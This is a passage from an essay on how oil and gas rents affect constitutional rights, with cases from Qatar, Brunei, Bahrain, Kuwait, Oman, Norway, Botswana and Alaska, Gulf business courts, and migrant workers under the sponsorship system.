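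The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens’ right to political participation* (2024) disputes that the change was lawful. Article 146 of the constitution, as reproduced in UN Women's *Permanent Constitution of the State of Qatar 2004* (2004), allows amendments to provisions on rights and liberties only if they grant "more rights and guarantees for the interest of the citizen", which abolishing a national election does not do.

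But the amendment changed Article 77, on the Council's membership, which is in the chapter on the legislature. The right to vote is in Article 42, in the part on public rights. *The Permanent Constitution of the State of Qatar* (2024), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, still requires the state to ensure the right of citizens "to elect and be elected, in accordance with the law", which Qataris can exercise in municipal elections. If Article 146 protects only the wording of Article 42, an emir can leave the right in the constitution and abolish almost every election in which citizens could use it.

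Jordan's kings have also used lawful amendments to gain power. In 2016 parliament took only a few weeks to approve changes that let the king appoint the constitutional court and the head of the paramilitary police without a minister's signature. Yet Jordan held an election for its lower house in September 2024, eight weeks before Qatar's referendum. The cooperation argument would predict this difference, because Jordan now raises most of its revenue from taxes, whereas Qatar relies on gas revenue and does not tax its citizens' wages.

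This comparison still covers only two countries, and Jordan's Western donors like to see elections. Qatar's gas income was also growing quickly when its rulers promised an elected Council. That income can help explain why they could easily withdraw the promise, but not why they made it, or why Sheikh Tamim kept it for three years and then changed his mind.

### Brunei's emergency

Brunei is a small sultanate on Borneo that has exported oil since the 1930s. Its 1959 constitution, adopted under British protection, promised to introduce more representative institutions "by progressive steps", as Constitute's *Brunei Darussalam 1959 (rev. 2006)* (1959) shows. In the first elections, in August 1962, a left-wing party that opposed joining the planned federation of Malaysia won every elected seat in the legislature. The party's armed wing revolted in December. The sultan declared an emergency, and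 British troops defeated the revolt within weeks.

The emergency has outlasted the revolt by more than six decades. Article 83 of the constitution limits a proclamation of emergency to two years but lets the sultan renew it any number of times, and Brunei's two sultans since 1962 have always done so. During the emergency, the sultan can make law by himself. The constitution thus lets him govern without a parliament, so unlike Kuwait's emir, he does not have to suspend it.

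Much of what the sultan decrees under his emergency powers has nothing to do with public danger. In 1992 he used them to amend the drug laws, through Brunei Darussalam's *Emergency (Misuse of Drugs) (Amendment) Order, 1992* (1992). He has also changed the constitution by order. Refworld's *Constitution of Brunei Darussalam* (1959) lists amendment orders from 2021 and 2024.

After a twenty-year break, the sultan reopened the Legislative Council (Majlis Mesyuarat Negara in Malay) in 2004 with members he had appointed. He amended the constitution to allow 15 elected seats, but has held no public election to fill them. The 2004 amendments also abolished judicial review, so no court can examine whether an emergency still exists. The Council's handling of emergency orders resembles parliamentary oversight, although the sultan chose its members. In February 2024 a minister gave the Council a list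 of the emergency orders from that year and the year before (Majlis Mesyuarat Negara, 2024). By late March it had approved two resolutions under Article 83 (Majlis Mesyuarat Negara, 2024).

Long states of emergency are common in countries without oil. Jordan's king imposed martial law during the 1967 war with Israel, and it lasted until the early 1990s. Tunisia's president declared an emergency after a bombing in November 2015, and he and his successors renewed it for the next decade. But Jordan held a parliamentary election in 1989 while still under martial law, and Tunisians freely elected a president and a parliament in 2019. Their rulers used emergency powers mainly against opponents and suspects, whereas Brunei's sultans have used theirs as the ordinary way to make laws.

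Oil probably helps explain how they could do this for so long. Brunei has no personal income tax, and the sultan has never needed a parliament to approve one. He also pays for a British battalion of Gurkhas, soldiers recruited in Nepal, to stay in Brunei. In the earlier inequality, that spending lowers F, the ruler's loss from a revolt. But the emergency began with a revolt and British help, and a sultan without oil would surely have declared one too.

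### Bahrain's two constitutions

Bahrain became independent from Britain in 1971. It modeled its 1973 constitution closely on Kuwait's, including the rule requiring an election within two months of a dissolution. The National Assembly had 30 elected members, and the cabinet ministers sat with them. Men elected the first Assembly in December 1973, the same winter that the world oil price roughly quadrupled.

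The following October the emir, Sheikh Isa, decreed a security law that let the government detain people for up to three years without trial. Most of the Assembly's left-wing and religious members opposed the law, though they agreed on little else. In August 1975, before they could defeat it, Sheikh Isa dissolved the Assembly and suspended the article that required a new election. The security law stayed in force until 2001, and Bahrain did not elect another parliament until 2002.

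During prolonged unrest in the 1990s, protesters in Bahrain demanded the return of the 1973 constitution. Kuwaitis had regained theirs after the Iraqi invasion, but Bahrain's rulers faced no such threat from abroad and had Saudi Arabia's support against their own people.

Sheikh Hamad, who succeeded his father in 1999, seemed ready to compromise. He repealed the security law, freed prisoners and in February 2001 held a referendum on a National Action Charter, a statement of principles for reform. The charter proposed a parliament with an elected chamber to make laws and an appointed one to give advice, and 98.4 percent of voters approved it. A year later he took the title of king and issued a new constitution on his own. It gave each chamber 40 seats and required the appointed chamber's consent for ordinary laws. If the chambers disagree, they can settle the matter in a joint session, where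 the king's appointees hold half the seats.

Bahrain's 1973 constitution required two thirds of the Assembly to approve any amendment, but the ruling family had kept the Assembly closed for 27 years. The king's supporters argued that the referendum had given him the authority he needed. His opponents replied that voters had approved a charter with an advisory upper chamber and had never seen the text he issued. The main opposition groups boycotted the 2002 election. The opponents have the better case, since the charter did not mention giving appointees an equal share in making laws.

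The timing of the 1975 dissolution fits the cooperation argument better than anything else in Kuwait's history. Oil revenue had risen steeply since the ruling family agreed to the Assembly, so it had less need of taxpayers by the time it closed it. But the family also faced strikes and an organized left, and rulers without oil have closed parliaments for similar reasons.

Jordan held no general election between 1967 and 1989, a gap nearly as long as Bahrain's. The king said this was because Israel had occupied the West Bank, which held half the seats in the lower house. Aid from Arab oil states paid for much of Jordan's budget in those years, so rent may have partly caused the gap.

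Tunisia is a stronger counterexample because its government relies on taxes, which are among the highest in Africa as a share of national income. In July 2021 President Kais Saied invoked an emergency article of the 2014 constitution and had soldiers block the gates of parliament, although the article required parliament to remain in session. He then ruled by decree and wrote a new constitution that greatly weakened parliament. It passed in a July 2022 referendum with turnout below a third.

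Tunisians could have withheld a large part of Saied's revenue, but few tried. Many were tired of a deadlocked parliament and at first welcomed what he did. In the inequality, p was low even though the cooperation share was high. A ruler's dependence on taxes therefore does not protect a constitution that people are unwilling to defend. It also follows that Bahrain's oil cannot be the whole reason its rulers succeeded.

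### Rights within the limits of the law

Many of the rights in Qatar's constitution hold only within limits set by ordinary law. Article 48 guarantees freedom of press, printing and publication "in accordance with the law", and Article 47 protects freedom of expression "in accordance with the conditions and circumstances set forth in the law". Neither article limits what the law may contain. If a law requires newspapers to have a license and lets a minister refuse one for any reason, the minister can keep a paper closed without violating Article 48.

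Some of Qatar's guarantees have no such qualification. Article 36 forbids torture, and under Article 38 "No citizen shall be banished". However, Article 41 lets a law determine who is a citizen, and gives that law the same force as the constitution.

Article 42 grants the right to vote only "in accordance with the law", which allowed the 2021 election law to exclude naturalized citizens without a constitutional amendment.

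Bahrain's 2002 constitution lets people express opinions "under the rules and conditions laid down by law", as long as they do not infringe Islamic doctrine or the unity of the people. But under Article 31, a restriction "may not prejudice the essence of the right or freedom". This should stop a law from removing the right entirely, if a court enforces it. King Hamad issued a press law by decree in October 2002, before the new parliament had met, so he wrote both the guarantee and its limits. In 2017 the information ministry closed *Al-Wasat*, the country's only independent newspaper.

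The religious condition in Bahrain's clause raises another possible explanation for the Gulf's record. Gouda and Hanafy (2020), in *Oil Curse, Islamic Constitutions, and Democracy*, find that constitutions which entrench Islamic law are associated with less democracy after controlling for oil and gas rents. They conclude that these constitutions, not oil, explain why Muslim-majority countries lack democracy. The comparisons with Jordan and Tunisia cannot rule this out, because Qatar's and Bahrain's constitutions name Islamic law as a source of legislation, while Jordan's constitution and Tunisia's 2014 text did not. But Kuwait's constitution also names it, and Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf. Chad, a largely Muslim country with a secular constitution, discarded its guarantees anyway.

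Oil does not explain the limiting clauses, because countries with little oil have them too. Tunisia's 1959 constitution guaranteed freedom of the press under conditions defined by law, and Jordan's protects opinion within the limits of the law. In 2014 Tunisians tried to constrain such laws by requiring any restriction to be necessary in a democratic state and proportionate to its purpose. President Saied kept a similar requirement in his 2022 constitution. But two months after the referendum on it, while still governing without a parliament, he issued a decree that punishes spreading false news with up to five years in prison.

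## Which promises are kept, and to whom

If rulers respect rights because they need cooperation, they should best protect the groups whose cooperation they most want. Comparing groups within Qatar has an advantage over comparing countries, because the emir, the constitution and the state's gas income are the same for every group. Qatar ended national legislative elections in 2024, but a foreign bank in Doha can still take a contract dispute to a commercial court staffed largely by judges from abroad.

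### English-language courts for investors

Oil autocracies tend to have less independent courts than other autocracies, but several Gulf rulers have built separate business courts for special economic zones. Qatar's center for commercial disputes describes these zones as a way to attract investors through low taxes, business-friendly laws and attractive ownership rules (QICDRC 2025). The courts follow the English common law tradition, in which judges develop much of the law through their decisions.

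The courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) work in English. The Dubai Supreme Legislation Committee's *Law No. (2) of 2025 Concerning Dubai International Financial Centre Courts* (2025) gives them jurisdiction over civil, commercial and employment claims that involve companies in the DIFC or contracts carried out there. They can also hear claims between any other parties who agree to this in writing, before or after the dispute begins. A textile importer in India and a supplier in Germany can therefore choose these courts even if neither has done business in Dubai. In the first half of 2026, 243 of the 810 new cases came through such agreements, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Courts attract parties from UAE, 22 jurisdictions in H1 2026* (2026). Most of these were small claims.

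Abu Dhabi's zone, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), went further and adopted English common law directly. When an English court decides a new contract case, the decision becomes a precedent there too. According to ADGM guidance, the zone also applies 47 English statutes, with some changes, and is exempt from the federal civil and commercial laws of the United Arab Emirates. A 2020 law confirmed that people and companies with no connection to the zone can agree to use its courts, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Middle East recent amendments to the ADGM founding law* (2020).

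Qatar is more selective. The Qatar International Court's *Overview* says the court hears disputes between companies in the Qatar Financial Centre, and between those companies and the centre's authorities, their contractors, their employees or residents of Qatar who deal with them. Since 2021 the court has also heard similar disputes in the country's free zones. Two companies outside the zones cannot simply choose it for an ordinary lawsuit, but they can choose it to supervise an arbitration held in Qatar.

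Investors can also avoid state courts through arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges and agree to accept their decision. Under a 1958 United Nations convention, courts in most countries will enforce that decision. A company that wins an award against a Gulf business can therefore pursue that business's property in London or Singapore, without relying on the Gulf state's ruler.

These courts protect only some rights. A publisher with an office in the DIFC can sue a printer there over a bill, but she cannot use those courts to fight a criminal charge over what she published. Investors' protection also depends on the ruler. Dubai's ruler appoints the chief justice, and the courts issue judgments in his name. Abu Dhabi's ruler can override the English rules in that emirate's zone by issuing a law that expressly applies there.

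A ruler who used these powers against one bank would frighten away the others, so he has a reason not to. Faisal Al Sahouti, the Qatari court's chief executive, told Qatar News Agency in a September 2026 interview that an unfamiliar legal system can put investors off (*CEO of Qatar International Court Highlights to QNA its Role*). The court offers them a familiar one, and has had 41 judges of 16 nationalities since 2010.

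The Qatar Financial Centre contributed only 2.2 percent of the country's GDP in 2024, according to the same interview. The treasury could easily survive without it, so the cooperation share, which measures a ruler's present income, cannot explain why Qatar takes such care of the centre's companies. The government seems to want them for the economy it hopes to build. *Transplanting English Law in Special Economic Zones in Asia* makes a similar point about resource-rich states in general, which hope to diversify by attracting finance and advanced technology. *New Legal Hubs* (2020) adds that undemocratic governments promote such courts partly to make up for a lack of legitimacy.

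### Oil companies and the price of oil

Governments have repeatedly taken the property of foreign oil companies, most often when it was worth the most. For much of the twentieth century, governments in developing countries depended on these companies for equipment, skilled staff and access to buyers, which should have made the companies the safest investors in oil-dependent states.

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied expropriations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. An earlier version of the study counted 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs, according to their VoxEU summary, *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*.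 Nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and resumed when prices rose again in the 2000s.

A government that can tax an oil company has no obvious reason to seize it. A tax that rose with the oil price would capture much of the windfall and leave the company with a reason to keep investing. But the company would have to trust the government to keep to the agreed rate, and the government also enforces the agreement. Guriev and his coauthors point out that such a contract has to be self-enforcing, much like the English settlement of 1688.

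A government will keep its promise to a company only while the company's future work is worth more to it than the assets it could seize today. Suppose the company's skill is worth $10 billion to the government over the coming years, and seizing its fields would bring in $7 billion at ordinary prices. The government leaves the fields alone. If the price doubles, the fields might be worth $14 billion while the company's skill is still worth $10 billion, so the government would gain more by seizing them. In the earlier inequality, G has risen while the cooperation share has stayed the same.

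Venezuela first used taxation to raise its share of oil profits, from about 50 percent between 1943 and 1958 to 94 percent in 1974, according to *Comment to "Oil Production in Latin America"*. It nationalized the industry in 1975. It later invited foreign companies back, but in 2007 it demanded control of their projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars, while Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave up their controlling interests and stayed.

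Other governments used environmental law. Shell sold a majority stake in Russia's Sakhalin-2 field to the state gas company after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its license, according to VoxEU. Arbitration offered some compensation to companies that lost everything. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion, but the company spent years trying to collect, and the award did not return its oil fields.

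The link with prices is persuasive, but it may be less certain than 73 cases suggest. Every country faces the same world oil price, so the evidence comes from only a few booms. In the 1970s, governments were also copying each other, and many had recently become independent. Comparing each country with its own past, as Guriev and colleagues did, cannot fully separate these influences from the price. But the new seizures of the 2000s make it harder to attribute the link entirely to the politics of the 1970s.

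The Gulf states of Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia also took over their oil industries, in the 1970s and early 1980s, and they now compete for foreign banks. Most of what makes a bank valuable can quickly leave the country, so the banks are harder to seize than the oil companies were, though they are not more necessary. Bates and Lien's model explains the difference well. An oil company resembles the model's farmer, whose field cannot move, and a bank resembles its wool merchant.

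### Owners with something to lose

Rulers of oil states may have another reason to protect business. *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* (Cammett, Diwan and Leber 2018) finds a U-shaped pattern in the Middle East. In 2014 the World Bank's rule of law scores were highest in the Gulf monarchies, where oil and gas rents reached about $35,000 per resident in Qatar. Scores were lowest in countries with moderate rents, such as Algeria ($1,595) and Iraq ($3,581), and higher again in Jordan and Morocco, which had almost no oil or gas rents.

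Their explanation is that a ruler has to give his people enough money to make rebellion not worth the risk. The payment he needs to make equals the oil income multiplied by the chance that a revolt would succeed, minus the private income that the fighting would destroy. Better commercial law makes people richer, which gives them more to lose from a revolt but also more money to finance one.

The table shows how this works with invented numbers, assuming that a revolt destroys 40 percent of private income.

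| Country and commercial law | Oil income | Private income | Chance of success | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rich in oil, weak law | 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Very rich in oil, strong law | 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 50 |
| Moderate oil, weak law | 40 | 20 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Moderate oil, strong law | 40 | 40 | 0.6 | 8 |

In the very rich country, citizens already have the means to rebel, so strong law only gives them more to lose, and the ruler saves 20. In the country with moderate oil, strong law doubles the chance of a successful rebellion and the ruler has to pay citizens twice as much, so he is better off keeping private business weak.

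Cammett and her coauthors admit they built the model to produce this result. The evidence is also thin, because it covers a small group of countries at one point in time, and nearly all the very rich ones are monarchies. The World Bank's scores reflect the impressions of businesspeople, who may know little about how a court treats a dissident. The larger study by de Soysa and colleagues, which followed countries over time, suggests the opposite.

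Still, the Gulf's commercial courts fit the model, and so does domestic demand for them. Cammett and colleagues note that the old merchant families want protection from the growing number of royals who expect special treatment in business. If they are right, a ruler may protect property even when he doesn't need the owners' taxes or work, because owners are cautious subjects. But he would have no similar reason to let them criticize him.

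### Welfare for citizens

Gulf citizens receive public jobs, housing help, free medical care and cheap fuel as benefits, not as rights. *Refinancing the Rentier State* describes these benefits as patronage in return for political allegiance, and notes that governments are now testing the arrangement with spending cuts and new taxes. In September 2016 Saudi Arabia's king cut state employees' allowances by decree, and seven months later he restored them the same way. Employees had no elected parliament to turn to in either case.

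Rulers with oil are not always so generous. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea to ask why some oil rulers spend so much on their people. Drago and Laine borrowed this comparison. By 2010 child mortality in Oman was down to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea, with similar rents per person, was still 109.

Child mortality normally counts deaths before age five, while infant mortality counts only those before the first birthday. If the labels are correct, the real gap in 2010 was wider than 9 to 109. The dates are a bigger problem. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, but Equatorial Guinea did not produce much until the 1990s, so its government had no similar wealth to share for much of the period compared, 1971 to 2010. The comparison shows how little Equatorial Guinea's rulers did with their money once they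 had it, but it makes their whole record since 1971 look like a choice, including the years before they had that money.

Oman's history is better evidence, because the same country had both a miserly and a generous ruler within a few years of finding oil. Sultan Said, who ruled until 1970, spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defense, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He thought schooling led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

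An uprising began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow monarchies throughout the Gulf, and they blamed the sultan for keeping Oman poor while oil money came in. In 1970 a separate group attacked army positions in the north, near the capital. Within weeks the sultan's son, Qaboos, overthrew him with British help.

Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971. The number of schools grew from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Qaboos could pay for them without cutting the army. In 1975 defense and security still took 45 percent of a budget that had grown more than sixfold in two years.

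British advisers had long pressed for schools and hospitals, so fear of revolt was not the only influence. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea on a global sample. They used V-Dem's ratings to identify organized mass movements that seriously threatened a regime, and separated those seeking to take over the central government from those seeking to secede. For each threatened oil-rich country, they combined data from unthreatened countries to estimate what would have happened without the threat.

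Access to health care and education became more equal in oil-rich countries over the fifteen years after a movement sought to take over the government. Secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated without such a movement. Results for primary schools were unclear, and separatist movements had no consistent effect, perhaps because better public services don't satisfy people who want their own state. Similar movements brought no reliable improvement in countries without much oil, whose governments could less easily afford both soldiers and schools.

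Revolts are not random, and bad schools may help cause them. Eibl and Hertog partly address this by checking that threatened and unthreatened countries had followed similar trends before the threats arose. They also found the effect only for left-wing movements, the kind most likely to demand redistribution, and did not find it when they replaced oil with mineral rents or foreign aid. The evidence for the theory is therefore narrower than its general wording suggests.

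They argue that citizens got welfare and not political rights because an oil ruler can pay for hospitals without giving up much of his own income or his control of policy. An elected parliament would take some of that control away. Repression also rose after threats in every group of countries they studied. Saudi Arabia responded similarly to the Arab uprisings of 2011, when the king announced about $130 billion in new spending and the interior ministry banned demonstrations.

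In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine object that a regime could go back to repression once the danger has passed. Oman's history suggests such a reversal may take a long time. The left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government went on providing schools and clinics, perhaps because taking them away would have given people a new reason to organize. Political guarantees came much more slowly. Qaboos issued Oman's first basic law by decree in 1996, after 26 years in power.

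### Citizens in public jobs, foreigners in private ones

Public employment is the most valuable of the Gulf's benefits for many families, and it also affects which other rights people are willing to defend. Most employed citizens of Kuwait and Qatar work for the state, while foreigners fill more than nine in ten private-sector jobs. Foreigners hold most private-sector jobs even in Saudi Arabia, which has many more citizens.

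In most market economies, workers and employers quarrel over wages, but both benefit when business grows. New factories create jobs and bring in taxes that pay for schools. Michael Herb's book *The Wages of Oil* (2014) argues that this shared interest breaks down in the richest oil states. When a Kuwaiti company expands, it mostly hires foreigners, and it pays too little tax to do much for public services. Citizens may instead get more traffic and higher rents. Their living standards depend on public salaries, which are paid from oil revenue.

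Herb uses this to explain why Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates developed differently. Kuwait's voters were mostly state employees and their families, so their parliament defended public salaries and obstructed projects that would have enriched business. The Emirates had no such parliament, so Dubai's ruling family and merchants could build ports, hotels and new districts with foreign labor, even though citizens became a small minority in their own city.

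This account helps explain Kuwait's parliamentary deadlock, since members who blocked privatization were protecting their voters' jobs. It also helps explain why merchants might not rush to defend an elected assembly, even though their grandfathers demanded one in the 1930s. They no longer need citizens as workers, and an assembly of public employees is likely to vote against them.

Herb's argument rests mainly on two countries, and Dubai had a stronger reason than Kuwait to develop other business because it had less oil. The separation between the two labor markets still matters for rights. Kuwaiti clerks can close a ministry by striking, but they cannot stop the construction sites, shops and private hospitals. Only foreigners could do that, and they have no vote and may not be in the country next month.

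### Migrant workers and the sponsorship system

Under the sponsorship system, known in Arabic as *kafala*, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on a particular employer, who arranges the visa and residence permit. In the system's strictest form, a worker also needs the employer's consent to change jobs or leave the country. Workers who walk out over unpaid wages can lose their legal status, and the employer can report them to the police for "absconding."

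Several governments have loosened these rules. Qatar ended exit permits for most workers in 2018 and for nearly all the rest in 2020, when it also let workers change jobs without their employer's consent. In 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month. Saudi Arabia gave many private-sector workers more freedom to change jobs and travel in 2021, but excluded domestic workers.

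In 2011 the United Arab Emirates began to let migrant workers change employers when their contracts ended, which gave those already in the country some bargaining power. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, 2016) found that these workers' earnings rose and that fewer of them left, since they could now find another job without going home first. But employers also wanted fewer new migrants and paid them less.

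Evidence from 2025 shows how incomplete the changes were. Amnesty International's *Locked In, Left Out* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 70 Kenyan women who had been domestic workers in Saudi Arabia. Many described working more than 16 hours a day for employers who took their passports and confined the women to the house. Women with good employers had less reason to talk to Amnesty, so the interviews can't establish how common such treatment was, but they do show that the authorities often failed to reach workers in private homes, where inspectors rarely go.

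In the same year, Kuwait reduced foreign workers' freedom to leave the country. From July 1, 2025, those in the private sector needed their employer's approval for an exit permit. Kuwait no longer had a sitting parliament by then, but the old one had represented only citizens, and many of its voters employed foreign servants.

Migrants who protest in public risk being detained and deported, as well as losing their jobs. In August 2022, three months before the football World Cup, at least 60 workers in Doha demonstrated over unpaid wages, some up to seven months late. Qatar's government promised to pay the missing wages, but it also detained some of the protesters and deported several. Migrants cannot legally form unions in Qatar, so they have no organization to defend their rights in the way Chilton and Versteeg expect unions to.

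Being foreign does not fully explain this treatment. A British banker in the DIFC is also a migrant whose residence permit usually depends on a job. If the bank withholds her bonus, she can sue it in English before a common law judge. A Nepali laborer on a building site outside the zone can use the DIFC courts only if his employer agrees, and it has little reason to. The banker's skills are harder to find, and she could work in London or Singapore. The laborer may have borrowed heavily to pay for his recruitment, and an agent in Kathmandu can send a replacement.

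### Needed as a group, replaceable one by one

Migrants in Gulf cities lack strong rights, even though the cities could not function for long without them. A simple version of the cooperation argument implies that they would have such rights, but it fails here because governments need the work done and don't need any particular migrant to do it.

We can show this by adding r, the share of the strikers' work that the ruler can quickly replace, to the earlier inequality. He then loses w·s·R(1 − r) in revenue instead of w·s·R. In the example where the cooperation share was 0.8, people could withhold 24, and the right held because the left side was 15 against a temptation of 8. If the ruler can replace 90 percent of the work, he loses only 2.4, the left side falls to 4.2, and the right fails. It fails once he can replace more than about 58 percent.

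Deportation weakens the workers' position further. Each worker has to expect the ruler to send the first strikers home, which makes joint action less likely (a lower p) and a revolt less dangerous (a lower F). It can also keep people quiet about smaller matters. Cammett and her coauthors suggest that petty corruption may be uncommon in Qatar partly because foreign workers fear deportation.

Replacing hundreds of thousands of workers at once would take months, and the countries that send workers can stop doing so. The Philippines banned new workers from going to Kuwait for several months in 2018, after an employer there killed a Filipina domestic worker and hid her body in a freezer. Kuwait then signed an agreement that was meant to let domestic workers keep their passports and phones. The pressure on Kuwait came from a foreign government, which could withhold many workers at once without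 exposing any of them to deportation.

Citizens are much harder to remove than migrants, so a ruler has a reason to keep them content even if their work is of little use to him. Kuwait has weakened this protection by withdrawing nationality from tens of thousands of people, because a former citizen may need a residence permit to stay in the country where she has spent her life.

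## Resource producers where rights held and where they failed

Norway has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s, and Botswana has depended on diamonds for about as long. In both countries people can still vote out the government and win court cases against it. Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to institutions older than its oil, and they conclude in *The Intelligence Curse* that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the AI version of the resource curse too. On this view rights have to be in place before the rents arrive, which would be fairly good news for today's established democracies. But the countries where rights held also had other advantages.

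### Norway kept its taxpayers

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, and its cabinet became answerable to parliament in 1884. All adult men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913. The union with Sweden ended in 1905. Phillips Petroleum found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in 1969, and production began two years later. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry, who says that by then the courts worked well, officials were rarely corrupt and the media watched the government closely. He is unsure how far countries without these advantages could copy Norway.

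However, Norway may not show whether rights survive when a state depends little on its citizens' cooperation. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30 percent of state revenue. Most of the rest comes from taxes on wages, spending and ordinary business, so the cooperation share is still roughly 0.7. With that share in the earlier numerical example, the left side of the inequality is 13.5 against a temptation of 8, so the right would hold easily even if the constitution were only a year old.

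Norway's government still depends on its taxpayers despite its oil fund. The state saves its oil revenue abroad, and under a 2001 guideline it spends only about the fund's expected return from the fund each year, now estimated at 3 percent. Drago and Laine value the fund at over $1.7 trillion. Three percent of that is about $51 billion, or $9,000 per Norwegian, far less than the state spends per person.

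Norway's old institutions may still deserve credit for protecting rights, but for a different reason. Parliament could have abolished income tax and spent the oil money instead, as several Gulf rulers did, but it chose to keep taxing and to save. If that choice kept rights safe, the institutions worked by preserving the government's dependence on its people, and Norway's case doesn't show whether they would have protected rights without that dependence.

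### Botswana's diamonds

Botswana is a better test because its government came to depend much more on minerals. The country became independent from Britain in 1966 as one of the poorest in the world, with an elected parliament and a bill of rights. Geologists from De Beers found diamonds at Orapa the following year, and the mine opened in 1971. By the late 1980s minerals supplied about half of government revenue and payments from a customs union with South Africa supplied much of the rest, so the government relied little on ordinary people's taxes.

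Botswana has nevertheless held elections on schedule ever since. The Botswana Democratic Party won all of them until October 2024, so skeptics could say it had never had to choose between the constitution and power. That month it won only 4 of the 61 elected seats. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was over, and the human rights lawyer Duma Boko took office on November 1. Diamond sales had slumped, which helps explain the result and may also have made office less valuable.

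Botswana's courts have ruled against the government on important matters. In 1992 the Court of Appeal sided with Unity Dow, a lawyer whose children were denied citizenship because she had married a foreigner. The law did not deny citizenship to the children of men who married foreigners. Parliament changed it three years later.

The San, the indigenous people of the Kalahari, got less from their victory. The government had moved them out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002. In 2006 the High Court ruled two to one that the 2002 removals were unlawful. The government read the judgment as narrowly as it could. It let only the people named in the case return freely with their children, and it refused to let them reopen a borehole. They had to go back to court, and in 2011 they won the right to use the water at their own expense. The San were a few thousand poor people with no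 economic or electoral leverage, and the government did very little beyond what the court ordered.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2003 that Botswana succeeded because its chiefs had long had to listen to criticism in public assemblies, and because the cattle owners who led the country after independence wanted secure property for themselves. This explanation is plausible, but evidence from one country cannot confirm it. It also suggests that the date of the constitution was not decisive, since the text was only five years old when the mine opened.

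### Alaska's oil fund and its dividend

Alaska is not a sovereign state, but its government depends on rent more than Norway's does. It repealed its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the state's oil fund at $91.9 billion and reports that the fund provides about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. The state would therefore lose very little revenue if most Alaskans stopped working.

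Alaska voters created the Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976. At least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar income must go into the fund, and the state may invest this principal but not spend it. The fund's earnings go to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". In 1980 the legislature decided to pay part of the earnings to residents as a yearly dividend.

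The first version of Alaska's dividend would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. Someone who had lived there throughout would have received over $1,000, and a recent arrival $50. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that this violated the federal guarantee of equal protection. Alaska then paid every eligible resident $1,000.

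A statute has set the formula since then. The state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that amount among eligible residents as dividends. If the five-year income were $20 billion, the dividend pool would be $2.1 billion, and 600,000 people would get $3,500 each.

In 2016 Alaska was short of money after oil prices fell. The legislature voted $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Residents received $1,022 each. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued.

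The case depended on a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids dedicating revenue to a particular purpose in advance. The delegates who wrote it wanted the legislature and the governor to weigh every program against the others each year. Wielechowski argued that the 1976 amendment had made an exception. Under the amendment, the fund's earnings went to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", so in his view a law could send them straight to residents without an annual vote or the possibility of a governor's veto. He could point to a 1976 legislative report that described the phrase as giving future legislatures "maximum flexibility", including the option of a dividend.

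The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree 2017). It held that the exception covers money going into the fund, which the amendment itself dedicates, but not money coming out. Nobody had told voters in 1976 that they were giving the legislature a sweeping power to dedicate the fund's income. Legislators had also appropriated the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently because they doubted they could pay it without a vote. Winfree wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

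One critic quoted in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* complained that a governor or the legislature could now ignore a statute that requires payment. That is roughly what happened, as legislators have typically paid less than the formula since the ruling, according to News From The States' *Alaska House passes draft operating budget*.

| Year | Payment per resident | Circumstances |
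|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Largest payment so far |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Budget negotiation |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Governor had proposed about $3,900 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 of energy relief |

The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). High oil prices in 2026 did not restore the formula. According to the Juneau Independent, a $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, while the roughly $3,650 dividend in the governor's budget would have cost $2.4 billion and left a $1.5 billion deficit. In KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), one speaker asks whether Alaskans would rather have large checks or schools that aren't falling apart.

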